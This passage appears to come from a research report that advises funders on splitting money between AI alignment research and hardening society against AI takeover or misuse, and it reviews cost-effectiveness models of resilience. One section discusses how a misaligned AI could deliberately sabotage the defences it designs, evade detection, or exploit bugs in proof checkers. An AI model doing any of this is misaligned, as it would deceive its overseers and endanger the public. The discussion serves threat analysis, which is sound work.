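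Limited computing power could slow takeoff further. Chan and colleagues conclude from limited data that software improvements alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if researchers need proportionally bigger experiments as models grow. They may not need them, because small experiments can already predict some of what works at larger scales. Cunningham and colleagues note that past algorithmic improvements have helped large training runs much more than small ones. If that continues, better algorithms would be of limited use until someone built the data centres to exploit them.

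AI might also speed up only part of its own development. Suppose two processes each use half of the computing power needed to train a model, and AI reduces what one of them needs to almost nothing. Training then takes about half as much computing power as before, and further work on that process can save little more. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts of this kind, in which progress speeds up and then stalls because of the parts AI cannot yet improve.

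They also think AI may accelerate first in work that a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics, while messier skills lag behind. A single set of scenario weights would then be misleading, because hacking ability could follow a nearly fast takeoff while the ability to run a biology laboratory followed a slow one. A funder might want separate weights for cyber and biological projects, and would probably find that pathogen detection has more time to produce benefits than software patching.

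Several of these researchers have worked together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Clark and Davidson both co-wrote the Chan paper, and one of Cunningham's co-authors helped produce the estimates of *r* that Chan and colleagues rely on. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that some observers do not accept the premise and see the use of AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

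On this evidence, a weight of between 10 and 40 per cent on a fast takeoff looks defensible. That range includes both the example's break-even weight of 36 per cent and the 12 per cent that applies if misuse is a tenth as bad as a takeover. Better forecasting might eventually narrow the range, but a funder who has to decide this year can't count on it.

### Betting on the scenario where money matters most

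A common shortcut is to act as if the scenario where one's work would matter most were true. When only one card can save their hand, card players play as though it is coming, because nothing they do matters if it isn't.

The shortcut of planning for only one scenario works when that scenario dominates, meaning that its weight multiplied by what the money would achieve there is much larger than for any other scenario. In the worked example, alignment research gets 0.12 points of its total from a fast takeoff, and hardening gets 0.12 from a middling one and 0.15 from a slow one. No scenario stands out, so a funder that planned for only one would ignore much of the good its money could do.

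People also tend to pick the most dangerous scenario instead of the one where money reduces risk the most. In the example, the risk of losing control is 40 per cent in a fast takeoff and only 3 per cent in a slow one. But a billion dollars, spent in the best way for each scenario, removes 0.4 percentage points of risk in the fast takeoff and 0.5 in the slow one.

The shortcut gets worse with each added assumption. For instance, mathematical work on alignment does the most good if takeoff is fast, is still some years away, and is followed by developers applying the results. If each of those has a 30 per cent chance and they are independent, the chance of all three is less than 3 per cent. Funding the work could still be a good bet if it would be enormously valuable in that case and few other people were doing it. The funder should at least multiply the probabilities before deciding.

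Another risk is that people deceive themselves into planning for the scenario in which their own work matters most. An alignment researcher can easily settle on one where alignment research is decisive, and a public health charity on one with pandemics.

### Choosing without probabilities

A funder that doesn't trust any set of weights can still look for a robust choice, meaning one that does reasonably well whichever scenario happens. The table reuses the invented numbers and assumes constant returns. A split's regret in a scenario is the extra risk that the best choice for that scenario would have removed.

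| Share to alignment research | Fast | Middling | Slow | Largest regret | Average with the 30/40/30 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| 48% | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.23 |

Giving 60 per cent to alignment research produces the best worst-case result, about 0.24 points. Giving it 48 per cent minimises the largest regret. At the original weights, either split scores only about 0.02 points below the best choice, so a funder who has little faith in those weights gives up little for the protection.

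Unlike diminishing returns, this gives even the small foundation a reason to split its money. But the reason depends on how the foundation feels about being wrong. If it only wants to lower expected risk and will use its best guess at the weights, it should still give everything to the side that lowers expected risk more.

Under a stricter rule, the foundation would minimise the risk that remains in the worst case. A fast takeoff is the worst case whatever the foundation does, so every dollar would go to alignment research. That seems hard to defend, since the foundation would be ignoring any benefit in the other scenarios, however large, to lower a 40 per cent risk by less than half a percentage point.

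These rules remove the need for scenario weights but still rely on estimates of what the money achieves, which are at least as uncertain. If a misuse catastrophe is only a tenth as bad as a takeover, the share for alignment research that minimises regret rises from 48 per cent to about 70 per cent. The results also depend on which scenarios are included, so anyone can change the result of a worst-case rule by adding a sufficiently bad scenario.

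Governments are getting similar advice. According to Clark in *Import AI 473*, RAND recommends that the United States maintain a "Freedom of Action" strategy of spending money now to preserve its options, because so much about the next phase of AI is unknown. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, has published 23 policy ideas for dealing with automated AI research. In *Import AI 468*, Clark (2026) calls them "low-regret" and says they give countries more options later.

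A foundation can stay flexible by funding a team of engineers who could work on either software defence or tests of AI behaviour, or by making a grant in stages so that it can redirect later payments. Flexible projects may achieve less than specialised ones, so this makes sense only if the foundation expects to learn something in time to use it.

### What it is worth to find out

A funder can use the model to estimate roughly what learning the takeoff speed is worth. A funder who knew the speed before spending would choose alignment research in a fast takeoff and hardening in the other two cases. With the example's numbers, this would remove 0.39 points of risk on average, compared with 0.27 for the best choice made without knowing the speed. The funder could therefore spend up to 31 per cent of its budget on finding out the speed and be no worse off.

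Real evidence is never that good. Suppose a study had two possible results, "fast" and "not fast", and was right 80 per cent of the time whichever was true. A funder that followed it would remove about 0.33 points, just over half of the possible gain. At 60 per cent accuracy the study would add only 0.01 points, and below about 57 per cent it would add nothing, because even a "fast" result would not change the funder's decision.

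On the same numbers, holding the money back until the speed is certain is worthwhile only if the delay loses less than 31 per cent of what the money could have achieved. The clearest evidence about speed will probably arrive once the takeoff has begun, when it is too late to start on a vaccine plant, so waiting is a poor way to learn. Funding earlier measurements looks better, provided the funder spends most of the budget in the meantime.

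One cheap way to learn about takeoff speed, suggested by Cunningham and colleagues, is to ask research managers at AI companies how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, with twice as much computing power, and with both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve little, then millions of AI researchers might not achieve much either until more chips arrived, and the funder should put less weight on a fast takeoff. Randomly assigning teams different amounts of staff and computing power would be a better test, but it would be expensive.

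They also want companies to publish how quickly their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people and computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. No public data exist on how much of their research budgets companies spend on running AI researchers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, but the current share can't be calculated because the starting share is unknown.

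A foundation can pay for surveys and for independent specialists to analyse the results, but it can't force a company to share its internal records. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to give officials and outside auditors standard reports on the automation of AI research. Until governments require this, measurement depends on companies choosing to cooperate, so a funder should get a promise of access before it hires the analysts.

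## Does hardening replace alignment research or make it more valuable?

In the scenario model, neither kind of spending affected the value of the other. But a funder who learned that alignment research had gone very well would probably want to change its spending on hardening, though it isn't obvious whether it should spend more or less. The two are substitutes if more of one lowers the marginal value of the other, and complements if more of one raises it.

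### Two layers of protection

In a model that covers only takeover, hardening and alignment research are substitutes, meaning that progress on one reduces the value of further work on the other. The model assumes the two protections are independent and defines risk as *m* (the chance of an attempt) times *t* (the chance that it succeeds). When *m* is 0.2, hardening that lowers *t* by 0.01 removes 0.002 of risk. If alignment research then halves *m* to 0.1, the same hardening removes only 0.001, because half of the attempts it might have stopped no longer happen. Likewise, halving *t* halves the value of any later fall in *m*.

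The effect is tiny for a single grant. In the earlier example's middle scenario, a billion dollars of alignment research lowered *m* from 20 to 19.6 per cent, which would cut hardening's value against takeover by 2 per cent. A foundation with $100 million can ignore that, but it matters more to people deciding how large each field should eventually become.

Hardening also keeps its value against misuse. In the same scenario, it removed 0.2 points of takeover risk and 0.1 points of misuse risk, so halving *m* would lower its total value by a third, from 0.3 points to 0.2.

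People who want to fund both often appeal to defence in depth, the engineering principle of stacking protections so that a disaster has to get through all of them. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience keeps some people alive to rebuild. The paper concludes that splitting the budget between all three is usually best, which works equally well whether the layers are complements or substitutes.

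Suppose *m* is 20 per cent and *t* is 60 per cent, for a risk of 12 per cent. Halving either one cuts the risk to 6 per cent because, as the reference entry *Defense in depth* explains, when layers multiply, the effect depends on the proportional change in a layer's failure rate. Halving the other one too cuts the risk to 3 per cent. The second halving removes 3 points where the first removed 6, so progress on either layer makes progress on the other less valuable. The second halving can still be the best thing to buy next. If the first halving of each layer costs $1 billion and a further halving of the same layer costs $4 billion, a funder with $2 billion should halve each layer once. The reason to split the money is again diminishing returns within each field.

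### When both layers fail together

All of this assumes the layers fail independently, but alignment methods can share weaknesses. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) check seven methods against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as an AI that learns to deceive its trainers early on.

The cheap methods, including training on ratings from people or from other AI systems, share almost all of their weaknesses. Dung and Mai based this assessment on their own judgements and call their analysis exploratory. They argue that researchers should often prefer a method with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one that fails under the same conditions as the others.

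They apply this only to methods for training or designing AI, but it is also a good argument for hardening, since an air filter, for example, works equally well whether or not a model has deceived its trainers. Suppose the existing alignment methods all fail together 10 per cent of the time. Adding another method that fails under the same conditions leaves the risk at 10 per cent. Adding physical defences that fail 60 per cent of the time, for unrelated reasons, lowers it to 6 per cent.

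A sudden jump in AI capability is different, because it could defeat both layers at once. Dung and Mai count it as a weakness of at least four of their seven methods, and it would also leave defenders facing attacks they had not prepared for. The scenario model includes this overlap, since both *m* and *t* are highest in a fast takeoff. Averaged over the three scenarios, *m* is 23 per cent and *t* is 63 per cent, and multiplying those averages gives a takeover risk of 14.5 per cent. The correct method, multiplying within each scenario and then averaging, gives 17.7 per cent. A funder who used the averages would overestimate how well the two layers protect people.

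### Buying time for research

The product model has a more serious fault if hardening changes *m* as well as *t*. Strong defences might lead an AI to put off an attempt, as in Buterin's argument about deterrence. Researchers could use the delay to discover that the system is misaligned and retrain it.

The value of the delay from hardening depends on how fast alignment researchers work. Suppose a team has a 2 per cent chance each month of finding and fixing the problem. A six-month delay gives it an 11 per cent chance of success. If doubling the research effort raised the monthly chance to 4 per cent, the six-month chance would be 22 per cent. The delay would then be nearly twice as valuable, so hardening and alignment research are complements in this case.

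They stop being complements once research is going well enough. If researchers make progress at a rate *a* per month and have *d* months in total, the chance that the problem survives is

e^(−*ad*).

More research raises the value of an extra month only while *a* × *d* is below 1, which corresponds to a chance of success below about 63 per cent. Above that, researchers will probably finish anyway, and faster research makes extra time less useful. Given Resolution's doubts about each of its own lines of research, the field may well be below that threshold, where extra time and extra researchers each make the other more valuable.

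The AI also gets stronger while it waits. If its chance of success would rise from 60 to 80 per cent during the six months, the delay would reduce the risk only if researchers had more than a one-in-four chance of fixing the problem in that time. Neither team in the example has that, so both would have been better off facing the earlier attempt. Hardening that delays an attempt therefore helps only if people use the time well, or if the defences improve along with the attacker.

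### Defences that an AI builds

People will probably rely on AI to design many future defences, from vaccines to software repairs. A misaligned AI could do this work badly on purpose. In the comments under Kokotajlo's post about AI 2027, he and Tom Davidson argued about whether anyone would notice.

Davidson thought sabotage would be risky for the AI. People might notice that it had missed an insight it should have had, and then train it to stop holding back, which could also remove the misalignment. Kokotajlo thought the AI would get away with it quite easily. He argued that if OpenAI's leaders cared a lot about preventing concentration of power, they would be developing better ways to govern companies and lobbying to make them compulsory. They aren't, but few people treat this as proof of bad intentions, because there is no agreement about what a well-meaning company would do. An AI could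 likewise run plenty of impressive defence projects and neglect the few that would stop a takeover.

Davidson then suggested a test in which the company asks the AI for the 50 most promising defences and separately asks human experts for theirs. If the experts have an excellent idea that the AI missed, that is some evidence of sabotage. He admitted that a company probably wouldn't go to this much trouble, and that it was unclear how much the test would help. Kokotajlo replied that outside experts could draw up a top-ten list of reforms for OpenAI today, that OpenAI would quite possibly be doing none of them, and that he thought complaining would achieve nothing.

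Lukas Finnveden spotted a weakness in the comparison. A few nonprofits have little influence over OpenAI, but the US government and most of civil society together would have a lot. A company's staff have that kind of power over their own AI. Kokotajlo accepted that things would be different if the whole company distrusted the AI. He had been imagining that the leaders trusted it and a few junior employees were worried.

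By the end, much of the disagreement was about whether the people in charge would be looking for sabotage. Even if they were, the evidence might be hard to interpret, because honest systems miss good ideas too. Suppose an honest AI would miss a particular good idea 40 per cent of the time and a saboteur 90 per cent. A manager who initially put the chance of sabotage at 10 per cent should raise it to 20 per cent after one miss. That justifies more checks, but it would hardly persuade a company to shut down its most valuable product. Five independent misses would raise the chance to about 86 per cent, so it helps to compare long lists of ideas.

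Comparing lists can reveal a missing idea but not a flawed version of a good one. Viliam, another commenter, imagined an AI that designs a virus along with filters that stop every virus except that one. People can catch some sabotage by testing the product. Engineers can measure how many particles a filter removes without trusting its designer, and a separate AI can try to break into repaired software. Such tests might not be enough against a superintelligence. Thane Ruthenis, discussing tools for holding such a system to a deal, warned that it could exploit bugs in proof-checking software or predictable mistakes in how people understand proofs.

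Alignment research therefore complements defences that AI builds. If a working defence is worth *V* and the chance that its AI designer is trustworthy is *s*, the defence is worth about *s* × *V*, or less if a sabotaged version makes people drop their guard. Raising *s* from 50 to 75 per cent increases the defence's value by half. The value of a water pump that staff can run by hand doesn't depend on *s* at all, and the value of defences that people finish and test before AI is capable of subtle sabotage depends on it much less.

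### Does alignment make misuse easier?

A criminal or a would-be dictator needs an AI that does what it is told, because one with its own goals is a poor tool for any plan with many steps. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many alignment methods help to produce an AI that follows instructions, so work that makes an AI takeover less likely may make catastrophic misuse more likely. (Leonard Dung also co-wrote the paper on shared weaknesses.)

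They reject the simpler claim that aligned AI must be dangerous by definition. An AI aligned with the interests of everyone it could affect would not help one group harm another. The problem lies in how people could use the actual methods:

- Learning from feedback includes training on human ratings and "constitutional AI", in which an AI grades answers against written principles. It makes models more helpful and honest, which also makes their answers to dangerous questions more useful. Anyone able to retrain a model can use the same methods to give it harmful goals.
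- Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity to make it, for example, more honest. The same technique can make it less honest. It requires access to the model's internals, so it is available to developers and to anyone who has stolen or downloaded the model.
- Corrigibility means that people can correct an AI's goals. People with bad intentions could redirect those goals too.

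Among technical remedies, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung favour robustness research, which keeps a model's behaviour stable when it meets unfamiliar or hostile inputs, because it does not produce methods for giving the model new goals. They also see promise in AI control, methods for preventing harm even if the AI is trying to cause it. They propose a research programme called "worst-case AI safety" to find protections against takeover that do not give anyone fine-grained control over a model's behaviour. They would like safety tests to cover misuse by developers and thieves as well as ordinary users, and alignment papers to include a short assessment of how others could misuse the method.

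If they are right, successful alignment research could raise the value of hardening. In the middling scenario, suppose the chance of a misuse catastrophe is 1 per cent and hardening removes a tenth of it. Suppose also that alignment research halves *m* but triples the chance of a misuse catastrophe to 3 per cent. Hardening's value against takeover falls from 0.2 percentage points to 0.1, but its value against misuse rises from 0.1 to 0.3, so its total value rises from 0.3 to 0.4. On these numbers, alignment research makes hardening more valuable if it more than doubles the misuse risk. The alignment research would still be well worth doing, because the overall risk falls from 13 to 9 per cent.

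Misuse risk might not rise that much, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the matter speculative. Training models on feedback also teaches them to refuse harmful requests, which lowers the risk as long as users can't get around the refusals. Companies will use this training whatever a foundation does, because customers want helpful models. A grant to find out whether a model has hidden goals probably adds much less to misuse risk than a grant for better ways to steer it.

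The type of hardening matters as well. Most of it would not stop the worst case that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe, in which a small group uses an extremely capable AI to dominate everyone else. Laboratory security would gain more value, because a thief who copies a model can retrain it as freely as its developer can. But it offers no protection against the developer, and for that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung look to governance. They expect measures such as compulsory outside risk assessments, or less racing between companies, to reduce the risks of both misalignment and misuse, and they think social measures rarely lower one risk while raising the other.

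### If alignment is not enough

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, makes a broader case for spending on resilience. It has three parts:

1. Alignment has no clear target. People's values conflict and change, and widespread use of AI may itself change the values by which people judge it.
2. Even with a fixed target, nobody can guarantee that a system will meet it in every situation. For sufficiently general systems, mathematicians have proved that no procedure can always tell whether a safety requirement holds. Rare failures also add up. A model that failed once in a million uses would fail a thousand times a day if people used it a billion times a day.
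3. Even aligned systems can cause harm through their effects on society. A small hacking group might give up when it meets unfamiliar software. An AI that explains the software and interprets its logs, both of which are permissible requests, could make the attack possible.

Großmann concludes that waiting for a solution that may never come would delay measures people already need, so money should go into resilience now.

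The second claim is weaker for a funder than it looks. Großmann accepts that the proofs concern worst cases and that narrow alignment problems may be solvable. A grant that lowers the chance of a takeover attempt by a fraction of a percentage point is valuable even if nobody can certify the chance is zero.

The third claim is more relevant, but the evidence for it is limited. In one experiment that Großmann cites, organisations of several AI agents met business goals better than single agents did but performed worse on ethical criteria. He concedes that neither this study nor similar ones showed that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. Some of the harms he discusses, such as a flood of AI-written submissions to public bodies, are also far from catastrophic. He replies that nobody can reliably identify the catastrophic risks in advance.

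People who think an aligned leading system would settle most other problems have a good reply. Kokotajlo argues that the best strategy against superintelligence is to make sure the most powerful AIs at any given time are aligned, and that it may be all right if weaker ones are not. He compares this to the way societies handle murder, which is to catch murderers because giving everyone body armour isn't feasible. An aligned system that stayed ahead of the others could find software flaws, design vaccines and notice when groups of weaker systems were causing harm. A defender of this view could add that such a system doesn't need a perfect definition of human values if it lets people correct its mistakes. The problems Großmann raises would then be real but fixable, unlike a successful takeover.

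The reply assumes that the aligned system arrives in time and that people can use it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that some solutions, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only if people work on them beforehand. It also recommends removing rules that needlessly hinder governments from using advanced AI. A health ministry that needs two years to approve a new tool would get little help from an aligned system during a two-month crisis. And a leading system that obeys its owners will protect everyone else only if its owners want it to.

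Even if alignment is insufficient, hardening and alignment research need not be complements. If AI would cause a certain amount of harm however well aligned it was, hardening against that harm would be worth the same whether or not alignment research succeeded. Großmann's argument is a reason to expect hardening to keep some of its value in a world with aligned AI, but only some of his examples, such as the hacking group, suggest that its value would grow.

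### How hardening could do harm

Developers might take more risks if they think society can cope with the consequences. Researchers call this risk compensation, and much of the evidence comes from road safety. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to compulsory safety equipment by driving more dangerously, so the equipment saved no lives overall. Later studies of seat-belt laws have mostly found that drivers compensate little, if at all, and that the laws save lives.

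That is mildly reassuring, but an AI company could respond more strongly than drivers do, because a driver who speeds risks their own life, while the company puts most of the risk on other people and may gain a lead over its rivals. It could also respond less, because a driver can feel the seat belt, while a company deciding whether to train a model may know nothing about a water utility's backup pumps. Public claims that society is ready for advanced AI seem more likely to affect that decision, especially if governments believe them, which was part of MIRI's warning about small hardening efforts.

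Even a slight increase in developers' risk-taking could matter. If hardening lowers *t* from 60 to 59 per cent, developers would cancel its benefit against takeover by taking risks that raised *m* from 20 to 20.34 per cent, a rise too small for anyone to measure. If a defence cut *t* to 30 per cent, *m* would have to double to cancel the benefit.

Alignment research has the same problem. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung mention in passing that alignment methods that work, but not reliably enough, could give a false impression of safety and make people less careful. Risk compensation therefore doesn't clearly favour either field. A funder can limit this effect by requiring grantees to publish what their defence or test fails to catch.

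Hardening could also draw people away from alignment research. Suppose a hardening project hires ten people who would each reduce risk by the same amount in either field. If four of them would otherwise have done alignment research, and nobody replaces them, the world gains the work of only six people.

How often this happens depends on the project. A ventilation engineer or an expert in wastewater testing would be unlikely to work on alignment theory instead. Security engineers who understand AI systems and managers who run research organisations could easily work in either field. Extra money may not replace them quickly, since even Resolution, with its large grant, expects to take two years to build up its staff. Cheap AI agents would probably ease the shortage only for routine experiments. A funder can ask applicants whom they plan to hire and what those people would do otherwise.

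### When each relation holds

The table sets out the conditions for each relation. A project can fall under several of them at once. For example, a project to build AI that repairs software needs a trustworthy model but may also employ people who could have worked on alignment.

| Condition | Relation | Where it matters most |
|---|---|---|
| The layers fail independently and hardening only lowers *t* | Substitutes | Large budgets, or after a breakthrough in one field |
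| Hardening delays an attempt, researchers are far from finished, and the attacker does not gain strength faster than they make progress | Complements | Defences that deter or slow an AI |
| AI designs the defences and people cannot fully check them | Complements | New vaccines, large-scale software repair |
| Alignment raises misuse risk enough to outweigh the fall in takeover attempts | Complements | Laboratory security, screening of genetic orders |
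| Aligned AI still causes a fixed amount of harm | Neither | Backup power, protection of public services |
| Both fields need the same scarce people | Substitutes, because each makes the other more expensive | Software security, tests of AI behaviour |

Takeoff speed affects which condition is likely to dominate. In a fast takeoff, people could not build many new defences themselves, so any defences they had not finished beforehand would have to come from AI and would be only as good as that AI's alignment. In a slow takeoff, people would have years to build and test defences without relying on the systems they feared. Hardening against takeover would then be closer to a substitute for alignment research, unless better alignment also led to much more misuse.

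## What have cost-effectiveness models of resilience and AI safety found?

The scenario model above used invented numbers. Two published papers by David Denkenberger, Anders Sandberg, Ross Tieman and Joshua Pearce use researchers' estimates in a similar calculation to compare preparing society for disaster with making AI safe. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (2021) covers preparations for a worldwide loss of electricity and the industry that runs on it. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (2022) covers foods that people could produce if smoke or dust blocked the sun.

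Both papers conclude that the next dollar would do more in preparation than in AI safety, which is roughly what this report calls alignment research. But the preparations are mainly for nuclear winter and grid failure, so the results don't show that hardening society against AI beats alignment research. Both papers still illustrate how such a comparison works and which guesses it depends on.

### What the money would buy

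A solar storm, a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere or a coordinated cyber attack could knock out electricity over a wide area. If that happened worldwide, fuel and fertiliser production would stop, and stored food would probably run out before anyone had repaired the grid. Hardening the American grid against solar storms and nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere would cost about $20 billion, and hardening every grid about $100 billion. The 2021 paper proposes a much cheaper backup plan for living without industry.

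About $5 million would buy ten shortwave radio stations that can reach across oceans and 4,000 receivers that can print instructions, all with backup power. This would put about 80 per cent of the world's population within about 40 kilometres of a receiver. The rest of the money would pay for government plans to move people to food and water, and for instructions, tested by untrained people, for tasks such as making water safe and converting a car so that cattle can pull it.

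The foods paper considers a nuclear war between the United States and Russia, which could block the sun for 5 to 10 years. The world stores about half a year of food. Some foods need little or no sunlight, including seaweed, mushrooms, sugar made from plant fibre, and protein from bacteria that eat natural gas. Around $100 million would pay for research, pilot plants and planning, but not for producing the food after the war.

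### From a disaster to a number

Both papers calculate the value of preparation in five steps:

1. Estimate the chance of the catastrophe in a given year.
2. Multiply by the number of years for which the preparations would stay useful.
3. Multiply by the long-term harm, as a share of everything humanity could achieve in future. Extinction would lose all of it, while a collapse that people might recover from loses less.
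4. Multiply by the share of that harm that the preparations would prevent.
5. Divide by the cost.

Each paper does this with two sets of inputs. In the 2021 paper, Model 1 combines Denkenberger's estimates with results from a poll at a 2018 conference on effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Model 2 uses Sandberg's estimates. The table shows the product of the average inputs for a near-total loss of industry.

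| | Model 1 (poll and Denkenberger) | Model 2 (Sandberg) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year | 0.3% | 0.09% |
| Years of usefulness | 25 | 20 |
| Long-term value lost | 16% | 7% |
| Share of that loss prevented | 40% | 3% |
| Long-term value saved | 0.48% | 0.0038% |
| Cost | $30 million | $50 million |
| Value saved per $1 million | 0.016% | 0.000076% |

In Model 2, for example, a 0.09 per cent chance of catastrophe each year adds up to 1.8 per cent over 20 years. Multiplying that by 7 per cent and then by 3 per cent gives 0.0038 per cent of long-term value, or 38 parts in a million, at a cost of $50 million.

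A dollar does about 210 times as much in Model 1 as in Model 2. The biggest source of the gap is the share of harm prevented, for which the poll's estimate is 13 times Sandberg's. People who roughly agree about how bad the disaster would be can therefore still disagree sharply about whether to pay for a plan.

Multiplying averages leaves out how unsure people are about each input. Sandberg, for example, put the cost between $5 million and $150 million, with a one-in-ten chance that the true figure lies outside that range. The papers account for this uncertainty with Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a random value for each input from its range and multiplies the values together. Denkenberger and colleagues drew 32,000 samples, using a variant that spreads the picks evenly across each range. They modelled AI safety in the same way. Their "confidence" is the probability,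 within the model, that a dollar of preparation does more than a dollar of AI safety.

Most inputs follow a lognormal distribution, in which a value ten times the median is as likely as one a tenth of it. The simulation also includes smaller catastrophes that disable about a tenth of industry. In Model 1 these matter about as much as the global collapse because they are more likely, but in Model 2 preparing for them is about thirty times less cost-effective.

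### How the papers model AI safety

Both papers use versions of an AI safety model that builds on earlier work by the Oxford Prioritisation Project, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Daniel Dewey. The 2022 paper gives the model's inputs.

The first is the chance of an AI catastrophe that destroys humanity's long-term potential. One method multiplies a 16 per cent chance of any such catastrophe over the next 100 years by AI's 26 per cent share of that risk, which gives about 4 per cent. The other estimates the AI risk directly, at 8 per cent. The model weights the first method twice as heavily as the second, for an average of 5.4 per cent.

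The model assumes that about 500 people will be working on AI safety by the time dangerous systems arrive, and that doubling their total work would avert 3 per cent of the bad outcomes. That averages 0.006 per cent for each of 500 extra researchers. Because returns diminish, the first extra researcher contributes about 1.4 times the average. Each new researcher also draws in others, for a total of 2.3 extra people including the first. Adding one person today would therefore avert about 0.019 per cent of the bad outcomes.

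A researcher costs $6 million over a career, so $50 million pays for about eight. Together they save 0.0088 per cent of long-term value, a little over twice what the same money saves in Model 2. The 2021 paper used an earlier version of the AI model with results roughly half as high, which would make the two estimates about equal. The AI model leaves out the salaries of the people each researcher draws in, which makes AI safety look somewhat cheaper than it is.

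In both papers, the expected baseline spending on AI safety is $3 billion, or 500 careers at $6 million each. Both estimate the effect of one more dollar on top of that.

Little had been spent on preparation, with less than $100,000 going to industry and less than $1 million to foods. The papers assume logarithmic returns, so the value of the next dollar is proportional to 1/*M*, where *M* is the total spent so far. The industry programme would raise *M* from $100,000 to $30 million, a factor of 300. On this assumption, the programme's first dollar is worth about 50 times its average dollar, and its last dollar is worth about a sixth of the average.

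### The results

Each cell shows the confidence that preparation beats AI safety, followed by the ratio of their average cost-effectiveness. A ratio above 1 favours preparation.

| Dollar compared with AI safety | Industry, Model 1 | Industry, Model 2 | Foods, survey | Foods, Sandberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next dollar when the papers appeared | 99+%, 5,000 | 99%, 20 | 98%, 400 | 99%, 100 |
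| Average over the whole programme | 95%, 100 | 76%, 0.2 | 92%, 20 | 97%, 10 |
| The last dollar of the programme | 88%, 20 | 50%, 0.05 | 84%, 6 | 93%, 4 |

The 2021 paper concludes with 50 to 88 per cent confidence that spending about $40 million on industry preparation is more cost-effective than spending on AI safety. That range applies to roughly the 40 millionth dollar. For the average dollar, it is 76 to 95 per cent. For foods, Denkenberger and colleagues summarise the result as at least 84 per cent confidence, which is the survey version's figure for the 100 millionth dollar.

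The two numbers in a cell can favour different options. In Model 2, the average dollar of industry preparation beats AI safety 76 per cent of the time, yet does only a fifth as much good on average. This can happen when one option is a long shot. If one project is certain to remove one unit of risk, and another has a one-in-ten chance of removing 100 units and otherwise does nothing, the first does better nine times out of ten, but the second removes ten times as much risk on average. AI safety is the long shot here because its estimates are spread much more widely than Sandberg's for preparation.

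A foundation that wants to lower expected risk should go by the averages. On average, Sandberg's inputs favour AI safety over the industry programme as a whole, and by a factor of 20 for the last dollar, even though the headline confidence figure is only 50 per cent. Denkenberger and colleagues think the confidence figures are probably more robust, because the averages depend heavily on how wide each range is. That's a fair worry, since a few extreme draws that nobody can check may dominate an average, but the confidence figures are a poor guide to spending because they ignore how much better one option is than the other.

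In a version posted online before submission, Denkenberger and colleagues wrote that AI safety is more important than preparation and should get more money in total. The model's results are consistent with this, because it compares the first few million dollars spent on preparation with spending on AI safety beyond $3 billion.

### Whose estimates these are

Denkenberger and Tieman worked for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a nonprofit that develops and promotes the kinds of preparation the papers discuss. They had rare expertise and a reason to hope for a good result.

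Outside opinion comes from the poll and the survey, and both are weak evidence. The people polled in 2018 had just heard a presentation on the subject. They chose between four ranges, and the model turned each range into a single number, so an answer of "10% to 100%" became 30 per cent. For the foods paper, ALLFED sent a survey to 32 researchers who study global catastrophes, and eight replied. Four of the eight had links to ALLFED, and two were authors of the paper. The paper acknowledges that this could make resilient foods look better than they are.

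The link to ALLFED doesn't explain every favourable number. Sandberg, who was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave far less favourable inputs than the others for industry, but his inputs for foods lead to higher confidence than the survey's do. He thinks a nuclear war would destroy only 7 per cent of humanity's long-term potential, compared with the survey's average of 42 per cent. But he also expects the preparations to stay useful for about 75 years, compared with 20 in the survey version, and to cost half as much.

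The papers also test how many preparation inputs would have to take pessimistic values at once before AI safety came out ahead. The answer is four to seven for industry and three to five for foods. But this test covers only the first dollars spent, where preparation has its largest lead, and it leaves the AI estimates unchanged. An error in those estimates alone could reverse the result.

### What the reviewers found

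The Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research, published three reviews of the foods paper, *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes*, with the authors' replies. The reviewers were the cost-effectiveness analyst Alex Bates, the probabilist Anca Hanea and the political scientist Scott Janzwood (david_reinstein, 2023, *Unjournal's 1st eval is up*). Out of 100, Bates gave the paper 40, Hanea 80 and Janzwood 65.

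Bates thought the paper could be unusually important for global priorities, but that it would be premature to move money from AI risk to resilient foods based on it. He objected that the main result is a ratio, so a mediocre case for resilient foods would look excellent beside a very poor case for AI safety, and both could be worse than doing nothing. He wanted each option compared with no spending, especially since markets might develop some of these foods anyway.

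The authors replied that they had also published absolute values. Their median estimate was that each dollar adds about 2 parts in 10 billion of humanity's long-term value, which comes to 2 per cent over $100 million. They took this as evidence that spending on resilient foods is thousands of times more cost-effective than a large foundation's last dollar. A sceptic could equally conclude that the inputs are too generous.

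Bates found the cost the least plausible of these inputs, calling it absurd on its face that $86 million could prevent some 40 per cent of the harm from a nuclear war. The model appears to assume that distribution networks survive and that producers could switch smoothly to new foods. The modellers conceded that their cost estimate was probably too low and said they had since raised it. They added that it covers only work done before the disaster, and that the model's nuclear risk excludes deliberate attacks and any war involving China. Including those risks would make the work look more cost-effective.

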